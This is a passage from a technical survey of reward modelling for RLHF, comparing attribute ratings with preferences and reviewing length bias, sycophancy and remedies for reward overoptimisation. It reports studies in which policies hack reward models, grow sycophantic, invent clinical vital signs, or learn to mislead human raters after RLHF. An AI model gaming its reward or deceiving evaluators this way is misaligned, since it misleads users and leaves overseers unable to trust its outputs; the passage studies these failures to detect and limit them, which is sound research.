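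Combining the two signals gave a further 0.7 points over the helpfulness model. A second stage on pairs derived from the old ratings scored only 92.9, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain, and the preferences seem to contain information that the ratings lack. The gain is modest, and it shrank to 0.3 points when the team removed training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark. The final step extrapolated the parameter change from the first model to the second, and the team tried 28 amounts of extrapolation before choosing one. Some of the last 0.4 points may come from that search.

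The ratings and preferences came from the same collection of prompts and responses, but the ratings covered about 20,000 responses, while the preference models were trained on 6,766 pairs. Raters marked both responses before choosing between them, and the strength of their preferences correlates at 0.90 with the difference in their helpfulness marks. People who had never filled in the rating form might have chosen differently. RewardBench tests only whether a model ranks two answers correctly, so a rating model doesn't do better on it for having scores that are comparable across prompts. It also doesn't measure what happens when a policy is trained against a model's scores.

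### Fine-tuning with ratings or comparisons

The original SteerLM experiment can't separate the effect of the method from that of the base model, because Dong and colleagues compared their 43-billion-parameter model with finished systems built on other base models. In the human evaluation, which used 80 prompts, their model's Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses) was 1040, with a 95% interval of 951 to 1126, compared with 981 (897 to 1070) for ChatGPT 3.5 and 977 (890 to 1064) for Guanaco 65B. The intervals overlap heavily, and Guanaco isn't an RLHF model. GPT-4 also judged an RLHF version of LLaMA 30B, but that model was a weak baseline, scoring 94.2% of ChatGPT's total, barely above the 93.2% for its supervised counterpart.

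*HelpSteer* improved on this by using Llama 2 70B as the base for every model it trained. One baseline used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The RLHF baseline used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

| Method | Human labels | MT-Bench | Mean length (characters) |
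|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | 6.29 | 604 |
| SteerLM | *HelpSteer* and Open Assistant ratings | 7.54 | 1,193 |
| SteerLM without the *HelpSteer* attributes | Open Assistant ratings | 6.90 | 825 |
| DPO | Open Assistant | 6.98 | 835 |
| DPO | HH-RLHF comparisons | 6.94 | 788 |
| RLHF with PPO | HH-RLHF comparisons | 7.21 | 832 |

SteerLM has the highest score, but it had 37,000 newly rated responses that the baselines didn't use. The fairest comparison is between SteerLM without those ratings and DPO on Open Assistant. They score 6.90 and 6.98, with answers of almost the same length, so most of SteerLM's lead seems to come from better labels, longer answers or both.

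Twelve volunteers preferred the full SteerLM model to the RLHF model 62.9% of the time and to Llama 2 Chat 57.5% of the time. Three of them judged the answers to each of 80 prompts. If all 240 judgements were independent, the 95% interval for the 57.5% figure would run from about 51% to 64%, but it should be wider because judges of the same prompt saw the same answers. People did seem to prefer SteerLM, but its answers were also longer, averaging 1,193 characters compared with 832 for the RLHF model. RLHF also took five times as much computation as SteerLM.

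*HelpSteer2* compares PPO, DPO and SteerLM 2.0 on one base model, but all three use human ratings or a predictor trained on them. For DPO, the helpfulness ratings determined which response in each pair was chosen and which was rejected. The experiment therefore compares ways of using ratings rather than comparing ratings with preferences. SteerLM 2.0 did best on MT-Bench, a DPO variant on Arena Hard, and PPO on AlpacaEval among the models trained with the ratings.

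PPO also lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 0.60 to 0.56, while DPO raised it to 0.63. PPO's score fell even though correctness had the largest weight in its reward. The team suspects that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format used to test the models on TruthfulQA.

Wang and colleagues come closest to a controlled test of the labels during fine-tuning. The models in the next table started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. AlpacaEval adjusts its scores for answer length. REINFORCE is a simpler policy gradient method than PPO.

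| Training | Labels | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO | Ratings turned into pairs | 32.6 | 47.7 | 1,609 |
| DPO | Preferences | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| PPO | Ratings | 38.2 | 49.3 | 1,506 |
| PPO | Ratings, then preferences | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | Ratings, then preferences | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

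The two DPO models had the same training set-up, and preferences gave clearly better results than ratings. But DPO needs pairs, so this comparison tests ratings in a format they weren't collected for and doesn't show that a predictor trained on ratings would be a worse reward. The PPO models seem to test this directly, and the one trained with the attribute predictor did much worse on Arena Hard than the starting model. However, its predictor was based on the older Llama 3 70B and scored 88.8 on RewardBench, compared with 94.1 for the other reward model. The other model's better base could account for much of the difference.

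The choice of algorithm made a bigger difference than either change to the labels. With the same reward model, REINFORCE scored 26.4 points higher than PPO on Arena Hard. GPT-4 models judged the responses on both benchmarks, and the report of these experiments includes no human evaluation of the fine-tuned models.

### Length mistaken for quality

People often prefer longer answers, and a reward model can learn to score length itself. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that longer answers accounted for much of the improvement in reward during RLHF. A reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's benefit over supervised fine-tuning.

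Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained for longer and got a less flattering result. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model with one point per hundred words and checked its answers with a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model. The checking score rose for about 1,000 updates and then fell, while the length reward kept rising. Singhal and colleagues had stopped after at most 400 updates, so the two findings are compatible. A little extra length may add useful detail to a terse model's answers, but the benefit runs out. (The checking model had learned from AI feedback, so its decline doesn't establish that people would have stopped liking the answers at the same point.)

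Kim and Seo then changed the reward so that length counted only for open-ended questions, and only if the answer stayed relevant and avoided repetition. For questions with a definite answer, they instead rewarded similarity to a reference answer. With these changes, the checking score rose reliably during training. This suggests that length is a useful part of a reward when other criteria limit its effect.

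*HelpSteer2* claims that attribute predictors have a built-in defence because they predict verbosity separately, and so can learn that a long answer isn't necessarily a good one.

Training a model to predict verbosity separately doesn't guarantee that its helpfulness score is free of length bias. With squared error, the best helpfulness prediction is the average helpfulness rating, however well the model also predicts verbosity. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters give the longer one an average of 3.4 for helpfulness and the shorter one 3.0. An ideal model predicts 3.4 and 3.0, so the bias stays in the helpfulness score unless someone subtracts it. The reward in *HelpSteer2* leaves verbosity out and makes no such correction.

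Predicting verbosity could still help a real model with limited data, because all five outputs share the same internal representation, but the closest test gives little support for this. Wang and colleagues' helpfulness-only model scored 93.0 on RewardBench, while their five-attribute model scored 92.4, even though its attribute weights had been chosen to maximize that score. The five-attribute model scored higher on the category with the hardest conversational pairs, 85.5 to 84.2. Neither comparison isolates length, which would require pairs of equally good answers that differ only in length.

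The data better explains any resistance to length bias. Response length in characters explains less than 1% of the variance in *HelpSteer2*'s helpfulness ratings, compared with about 4% in *HelpSteer*. A model is less likely to learn to favor long answers if its training data doesn't rate them higher. Instructions to raters can have the same effect on comparisons, and Wang and colleagues told theirs to prefer the shorter answer when two were otherwise tied.

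The lengths of the fine-tuned models' answers give mixed support for NVIDIA's argument. PPO against the attribute predictor shortened answers by 13%, while PPO against the model trained on both kinds of label lengthened them by 7%, which fits the argument. But with DPO, pairs made from ratings produced answers about 100 characters longer than preferences did.

Separate verbosity ratings let users control answer length. In *HelpSteer*, raising the requested verbosity increased the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters. This control can also inflate the method's evaluation scores. Leaving verbosity out of the labels made answers 14% shorter and lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.54 to 7.07, so at least part of SteerLM's advantage may have come from asking for long answers.

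### Raters who reward the wrong answer

Some failures originate in the human preference data used to train the reward model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed such data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

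Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this in their own data. They used a language model to check raters' written explanations of their choices for factors taken from Sharma and colleagues' work. It found sycophancy in 1.4% of the explanations and stylistic factors, such as friendliness or humour, in 5.9%. The team took this as a sign that its guidelines had kept raters focused on substance. This is weak evidence, because raters may not notice when an agreeable answer sways them, and those who do would probably give a more respectable reason.

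Ratings have the same problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people talk to AI models about personal conflicts. Participants rated sycophantic responses higher in quality, although those responses made them less willing to repair the conflict. The hearts in Meta's experiment and the thumbs OpenAI used for GPT-4o were also reactions to individual replies, so user feedback can go wrong in this way even when nobody compares two answers.

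Training can also make raters' mistakes more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long texts. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming problems.

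These people were judging whether an answer was correct, as raters do when they score correctness. A predictor trained on their judgements would learn to give high scores to the misleading answers. But that study didn't include a policy trained on attribute ratings, so it doesn't show whether the effect would be as large.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that an answer's assertiveness changed how many factual errors raters perceived, even when they were asked to mark errors separately from overall quality. Using expert raters may help more than changing the rating form. Kim and Seo cite research in which crowd workers often judged answers by surface qualities such as conciseness, while experts paid more attention to factual accuracy and completeness.

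Seeing two answers could help a rater who doesn't know the subject. If they give different dates for the same event, at least one must be wrong, so the rater has a reason to check that a single, confidently stated date wouldn't provide. This advantage disappears if both answers make the same mistake. A developer collecting ratings can provide the same advantage by showing both answers, as *HelpSteer2* did.

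### Where the two methods differ

Sources differ on where to draw the line between this method and standard RLHF. Black and colleagues describe training against the LAION aesthetic predictor as RLHF because the predictor was trained on human judgements. DPO can train on pairs derived from ratings, and the strongest reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* was trained first on ratings and then on preferences. It is therefore more useful to identify the labels and loss used to train a reward than to ask whether the method is called RLHF.

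The table covers both reward models and the policies trained against them. Its last column refers to the studies discussed in this section.

| | Standard RLHF | Attribute predictor | Controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared failures** | | | |
| Raters favour agreeable or persuasive wrong answers | Yes | Yes | None of the size of the effect |
| Fine-tuning exploits prediction errors | Yes | Yes | None with matched labels and policies |
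| **Differences of degree** | | | |
| Accuracy at picking the better answer | 92.7 on RewardBench | 93.0 on RewardBench | One, using the same base model and raters |
| Length bias | Well documented | Depends on the ratings | None that isolates length |
| Quality of the fine-tuned model | Better in one DPO test | Worse when ratings become pairs | None with equally strong reward models |
| **Differences of kind** | | | |
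| Comparing scores across prompts | Impossible from comparisons alone | Possible if raters share a scale | Not needed: follows from the loss |
| Meaning of a score gap | How consistently people choose | How far apart their marks are | Not needed: follows from the loss |
| Trade-offs between attributes | Raters make them when choosing | Developers set them through weights | None of which choice works better |

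## Detecting and limiting the divergence

The average predicted rating rises during fine-tuning whether the outputs are improving or the policy is exploiting the predictor, so it can't show which is happening. Testing the predictor on held-out human ratings gives better evidence, but those ratings are usually of outputs from before fine-tuning. Predictors that do equally well on them can give different ratings to outputs produced afterwards.

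Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this disagreement in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human labels, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The largest models picked the better of two Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time when choosing the best of 16 outputs. Some of those choices were probably between nearly equal outputs. More worryingly, the models' rankings of summaries agreed less as reinforcement learning went on, especially under a weak KL penalty.

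### A second predictor as a check

A developer can score the fine-tuned outputs with a predictor that wasn't used in fine-tuning. This exposes errors that only the reward predictor makes, but two predictors trained on the same ratings will share some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger T5 model trained on the same comparisons as their reward models, and again with PaLM 2, which wasn't trained on them. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from the starting model. PaLM 2 has biases of its own, but the result suggests that the T5 model scored the policies too highly.

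Shared pretraining causes a similar problem. When one reward model selected the outputs, other reward models from the same pretraining run scored them higher than those from different runs did. If the raters overvalued confident answers, every predictor trained on their ratings would tend to do the same, regardless of pretraining.

*InfoRM* (2024) proposes detecting divergence from the reward model's internal representation of the outputs rather than from another score. Such a check might detect a shift toward unusual outputs before anyone rates them, but an unusual output can also be a good one.

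### Fresh ratings from people

New human ratings measure $H$ on the outputs that the fine-tuned policy produces. The raters should be blind to which model wrote each output, and they should rate outputs from the starting policy in the same session. If the mean predicted rating has risen by 1.2 points and the mean human rating by 0.4, fine-tuning has added 0.8 points of prediction error.

If the human ratings have also risen by 1.2 points, the predictor passes the test on average, but the raters could still be wrong. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, so their approval would have risen with no gain in accuracy. *ODIN* (2024), which proposes a reward model with a separate score for length, warns that a long, well-formatted but less helpful response can deceive human evaluators. Blinding the raters doesn't prevent this, because the response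 itself misleads them.

Small samples can also miss rare faults. If 1% of outputs have a fault, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no faulty ones. With 300 outputs, that chance falls to 5%.

Testing the raters requires a measure that doesn't depend on their quick impressions, such as an answer key, the judgment of an expert with more time, or a record of whether the advice worked. These measures also only approximate $U$, but they are likely to fail in different ways from the raters.

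### Paired audits

An audit can also target one suspect feature. The auditor takes an output, makes a second version that differs only in that feature, and compares the scores. Writing $\Delta$ for the change that the feature causes, the decomposition from the first section becomes

$$\Delta R - \Delta U = (\Delta H - \Delta U) + (\Delta R - \Delta H).$$

Scoring both versions with the predictor gives $\Delta R$ and takes little compute. Measuring $\Delta H$ requires people to rate both versions. If the predictor adds half a point for a cheerful closing line and raters add nothing, the predictor is wrong. If both add half a point, someone still has to check whether the line makes the response better.

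Changing only one feature of an output is difficult. OpenAI's goblin audit, for example, couldn't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the answers' playfulness. Even a careful edit can leave a clumsy sentence. Adding the feature to some outputs and removing it from others helps, because clumsiness would lower the score in both cases, while a real effect would change sign.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, tested reward models with four such edits, which padded a response, capitalised its harmful words, repeated its harmful phrases or misspelled its harmful words. A reward model failed if an edit made a bad response outscore a good one. They also searched for unsuspected faults by having a well-behaved policy write a response one token at a time, choosing from its likely continuations the one that the reward model scored lowest. This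 should produce a good response with an undeservedly low score. Running the search in reverse, with a policy trained on flipped preferences, produces bad responses with high scores.

The search found more wrongly scored good responses than either random edits or edits to features that a language model had been told to vary. Pathmanathan and Huang then added corrected examples, built from 5% of the original training pairs, and retrained the reward model. The retrained model was more robust to the edits and stayed as accurate on ordinary test data. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and two safety datasets. Google's Gemini judged whether each altered response was still good or bad, so any mistake it shares with the reward model would go unnoticed.

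Counting features is even easier and doesn't need a judge. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the share of answers containing a list rose from about 8% in the human comparison data to roughly 50% after fine-tuning. Comparing policies trained with different weights on one reward, as Meta did with its Love predictor, shows which features become more common as that weight increases. An auditor can use these counts to decide what to test, but can't tell from them whether a change is bad.

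### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move to exploit errors in the reward, but it doesn't correct them. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like early stopping. They also point out that PPO itself penalises distance from a recent version of the policy instead of the original one. This penalty seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they didn't know why.

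In the *ODIN* experiments, a heavier KL penalty prevented answers from becoming too long, but it also kept the policy close to its starting point and lowered its win score. A developer can't get a large improvement if the policy hardly changes.

Distance is also a poor measure of danger, because the harm depends on where the errors are, as Wahi argues. Suppose a bad output starts with a probability of 10%. Raising it to 50%, and shrinking everything else in proportion, takes a KL divergence of only 0.51. If the bad output starts at one in a million, the same change takes 6.2. A limit of 1 would rule out the second change and allow the first. (Heavy-tailed errors can defeat the penalty altogether.)

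Early stopping also requires knowing when to stop. The obvious solution is to collect fresh human ratings throughout training and stop when they fall, which *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024) describes as simple but expensive. This method also fails if the raters rate the policy's mistakes highly.

### Ensembles of predictors

An ensemble combines several predictors in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the models' scores.

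Suppose five predictors score a strange reply 3.8, 3.6, 3.7, 3.9 and 1.0, and all score an ordinary reply 3.0. The strange reply has a mean of 3.2, so it still ranks above the ordinary one by mean score. Its lowest score is 1.0, and its mean minus half the variance is about 2.6, so it ranks below the ordinary reply under both cautious rules.

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter model supplying the gold reward and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped at random to imitate disagreement between human raters. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold reward over a single model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when labels were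 noisy.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human labels. Their best ensembles combined models from different pretraining runs. Under best-of-n sampling on the summarisation task, the outputs selected by such an ensemble beat the starting policy's in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose models differed only in fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for a single model. The judge was the larger T5 model trained on the same data, so all three figures may be too high.

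The gain is limited because the members share errors. If each predictor's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the mean of $k$ predictors has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Averaging five predictors with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single predictor's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more predictors can't bring it below half. Correlated errors also weaken the cautious rules, which rely on differences between the predictors' scores, because predictors that make the same mistake give similar scores.

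Eisenstein and colleagues found several mistakes of this kind. The habit of writing lists appeared in the ensemble as well as in three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more text from the original post. The ensemble's members had all extrapolated in the same direction from a slight tendency in the data. Coste and colleagues' random label flips contain no such tendency for the members to learn, which may partly explain why ensembles did so well in their experiment.

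Eisenstein and colleagues also tested a model that scores whether a summary is consistent with its source, which is close to an attribute predictor. Fine-tuning on this score made the summaries shorter and stripped out numbers, and using an ensemble of five predictors helped little. The predictors may have been accurate, since a short, vague summary can be perfectly consistent with its source. They all scored consistency, so combining them didn't add a measure of informativeness.

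Ratings from several attribute predictors are easier to combine than scores from reward models trained on comparisons, because a developer can use them directly. Each comparison-trained model has an arbitrary offset for a given prompt, so the lowest or median score across models is meaningless unless training first fixes that offset.

*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensemble designs that need less compute, in which the members share most of their parameters or the developer averages several models' parameters into one model. Members that start from the same pretrained model probably also share more of its errors.

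### Caps on each reward

Moskovitz and colleagues try to stop each reward at the level where it ceases to be useful. They call this level the proxy point. Let $v_i$ be the policy's mean score on reward $i$ and $\theta_i$ its proxy point. In the most successful version, the policy stays as close as possible to its starting point while every $v_i$ equals $\theta_i$. Training maximises

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i - \theta_i)$$

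over the policy, while adjusting the weights $\mu_i$. When a reward is below its target, its weight rises. When it is above, the weight falls and can become negative, so that further gains count against the policy.

With a single reward, the ideal solution is one that a KL penalty could also have produced, because the policy that reaches a given mean reward at the smallest divergence is the optimum for some $\beta$. The method therefore has more to offer with several rewards, where it replaces fixed weights with weights that change during training. (*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts it to one learned reward model, where in theory this advantage disappears.)

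Moskovitz and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-2 on everyday dialogue. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of wording and diversity as a proxy for the true objective. Two constrained methods beat ordinary PPO, even though PPO's reward weights were chosen through an equally large search. The version with exact targets was also more stable when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low made the results worse.

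The best proxy point for each reward also depended on the other reward. Proxy points found by studying both rewards together worked better than those found one at a time, so a developer who adds or changes one reward may have to reset all of them.

Caps can limit the damage from an omitted attribute. In the square-root example from the section on omitted attributes, a target of 0.5 for beauty would keep the generator at the best split, even though the reward doesn't measure fit to the prompt. But finding that target requires measuring overall value. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods need some access to the true objective. Their experiment used only two rewards and no human ratings, so it is weak evidence about how well people could set caps for a modern chatbot.

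### Separating quality from length

*ODIN*'s reward model gives each response a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. Their sum has to explain people's choices, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. An extra term pushes the effect of length into the length score:

$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L),$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch. This is lowest when quality is uncorrelated with length and the length score tracks it perfectly. The developer then throws the length score away and fine-tunes on quality alone.

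Language-model judges also favour long answers, so the experiments trained many policies and compared the best win score that each method reached at a given length. *ODIN* reached higher scores than an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary model had a larger search and two safeguards, a limit on extreme rewards and a penalty on length. A direct length penalty helped less. Tightening the limit on how far PPO can move the policy in one update gained about 2.5 points without the other safeguards.

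The method can reduce rating error as well as prediction error. If raters like long answers for their own sake, that bias goes into the score that the developer discards. But the loss removes the correlation with length whether it comes from bias or merit, so if longer answers in the data also contain more useful information, some of the credit for that information will be lost.

The correlation is computed across prompts, so in theory the model could also bring it to zero by using its arbitrary offsets to lower the scores for prompts with long answers. It would still score the longer answer to each question higher. The improved policies suggest that this didn't happen much. An attribute predictor trained on ratings is less able to do this.

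Length is easy to name and count. Applying the same method to flattery would first require a measure of flattery.

### New ratings on current outputs

A developer can also pause training, collect ratings on the policy's current outputs, retrain the predictor and continue. Dandapanthula and colleagues call this the usual but expensive defence against reward hacking, since every round needs new labels and another training run.

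It works because optimisation makes the predictor's mistakes common. In the toy example from the first section, the strongest optimisation would raise the number of bad outputs in a sample of 100 from about 2 to about 86. Raters would almost certainly notice the problem, but the policy would already have learned to produce these outputs, and the repaired predictor may have other errors that appear in the next round.

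### Envelope sampling

Dandapanthula and colleagues try to choose a better set of outputs to label before the final training run. Let $\nu$ be the distribution that those outputs come from, $H$ the label that people give and $R$ the corrected predictor. They prove that training against $R$ instead of $H$ costs at most

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,C(\nu)\,\operatorname{Var}_\nu(H-R),$$

measured in human reward less the KL penalty. The variance is small if the corrected predictor agrees with people on the labelled distribution. The coverage factor $C(\nu)$ is large if some policy that training might plausibly produce makes an output far more often than $\nu$ does.

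The envelope is the distribution with the smallest coverage factor. It gives each output a probability proportional to the highest probability the output could have after training on any plausible reward. In practice, the developer trains a policy against the uncorrected predictor and samples outputs from that policy, with a higher chance of keeping those the policy was less likely to produce. People then label the kept outputs.

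In the stylised model described earlier, about 19,800 envelope labels would have a 95% chance of correcting all 1,000 bad outputs. Even 186,000 labels from the starting policy would be unlikely to correct them all.

One experiment used a small Qwen model that writes clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. Another Qwen model scored the notes for completeness and overrated those with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. The team labelled eight notes, had a language model revise the scoring instructions based on those labels, and trained on the new scores.

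| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling notes from the starting policy | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling notes from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope labels prevented the damage, but quality barely rose above its starting level. GPT-5.6 Terra, not physicians, supplied both the labels and the quality scores, so the experiment shows agreement with that model but not whether doctors would prefer the notes.

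In a sycophancy test with answer keys, the policy could choose only between the right answer to a trivia question and a wrong one that the user believed. It chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising against a judge that favoured agreement raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels from the starting policy, the error rate was still above 33%, while 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%. The team calculated the optimised policies exactly instead of training them, which isolates the effect of the labels but leaves out the difficulties of real training.

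The theory assumes that both the human reward and the corrected predictor are close to the current predictor, which a developer usually can't check. The team found that the extra weight on unlikely outputs mattered when the predictor overrated some bad outputs more than others. Otherwise, a developer could presumably label ordinary samples from the exploited policy.

### Labelling where the policy and predictor disagree

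Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, choose outputs for labelling by a different rule. They sample eight responses to each prompt from the starting policy and compute a conflict score for each:

$$\left|\frac{R(x,y)-\mu_R}{\sigma_R} - \frac{\log \pi_0(y \mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|.$$

Each fraction shows how many standard deviations a response is from the average for its prompt. The score is high when a response has a high reward but a low probability under the policy, or the reverse. Prompts go to raters if their average conflict is high and their rankings disagree strongly enough. The raters' labels then help retrain the reward model.

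The tests started with a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and a deliberately limited 1-billion-parameter reward model. Other models stood in for human raters. On a helpfulness task, PPO with the original reward model ended with a gold reward of −2.32. Labelling random examples raised this to 1.03, and labelling the same number of high-conflict examples instead raised it to 3.36. On a safety task, where lower is better, the corresponding scores were 3.92, −0.64 and −2.90.

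The labels for these results came from the same reward models that the paper treats as its gold standard. This overlap probably doesn't explain the advantage over random selection, because labels from GPT-4o gave similar results.

The paper also reports that results improved as the conflict threshold rose, even though fewer examples qualified, and presents this as evidence for the method. But random selection also improved as its sample shrank to match, with results of 0.22, 0.51 and 1.03 on the helpfulness task. Something other than the method, perhaps the training settings, must account for part of the trend. Comparing the method with random selection at the same sample size gives better evidence.

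The method assumes that the starting policy is strong enough that its agreement with the predictor can usually be trusted. It will miss mistakes that both make. It also samples only eight responses per prompt, all from the starting policy, so its samples will seldom include the very rare outputs that envelope sampling is meant to find.

### Which errors each remedy reduces

The table separates mistakes in answering the rating question from qualities the question omits, although the original decomposition counts both as rating error.

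| Remedy | Prediction error | Raters' mistakes | Omitted qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | Limits exploitation only | Limits exploitation only | Limits exploitation only |
| Ensemble | Reduces errors that members don't share | No effect | No effect |
| Caps on each reward | Limit exploitation if set correctly | Limit exploitation if set correctly | Limit exploitation if set correctly |
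| Separate length score | Reduces errors about length | Reduces a bias towards length | No effect |
| New ratings on current outputs | Reduce errors that the policy now exploits | Need better raters | Need a new question |
| Envelope sampling | Reduces errors that training would exploit | Needs better labels | Needs a new question |
| Conflict-aware labelling | Reduces errors where policy and predictor disagree | Needs better labels | Needs a new question |

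### A phrase that raters like

Suppose some replies open with "You're already on the right track". Raters find this encouraging and rate these replies 0.3 points higher for helpfulness. But users tend to skip the correction that follows, which makes the reply worth 0.2 points less. The predictor has learned the raters' reaction exactly, so $\Delta R = \Delta H = 0.3$ and $\Delta U = -0.2$.

An ensemble wouldn't help, because every member would add 0.3 for the phrase, leaving no disagreement to detect. New ratings from the same people would confirm the score. Envelope sampling would probably collect many replies with the phrase, and conflict-aware labelling might flag some if the starting policy rarely used it, but both methods would then send those replies to the raters who like the phrase. In a user trial based on approval, like the one GPT-4o's sycophantic update passed, the phrase would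 count as an improvement.

A KL penalty would slow the phrase's spread. If 2% of the starting policy's replies contain the phrase and replies don't differ in any other way, the optimal policy uses it in 3.6% of replies with $\beta = 0.5$ and in 29% with $\beta = 0.1$. A cap could stop the rise, but only if the developer had set it using a measure of usefulness instead of the raters' approval.

Counting phrases would reveal the jump from 2% to 29%, and a paired audit would show that the predictor rewards the words themselves, but neither would show whether the phrases do harm. To test that, the developer could randomly assign users to receive the same replies with or without the phrases and record whether they solved their problem. If the phrases lowered the success rate from 70% to 65%, the test would need about 1,400 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

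The developer could then tell raters to ignore the phrase, or score it separately and discard that score, as *ODIN* does with length. Either change would deal with this phrase, but the policy might still learn another wording with the same meaning.
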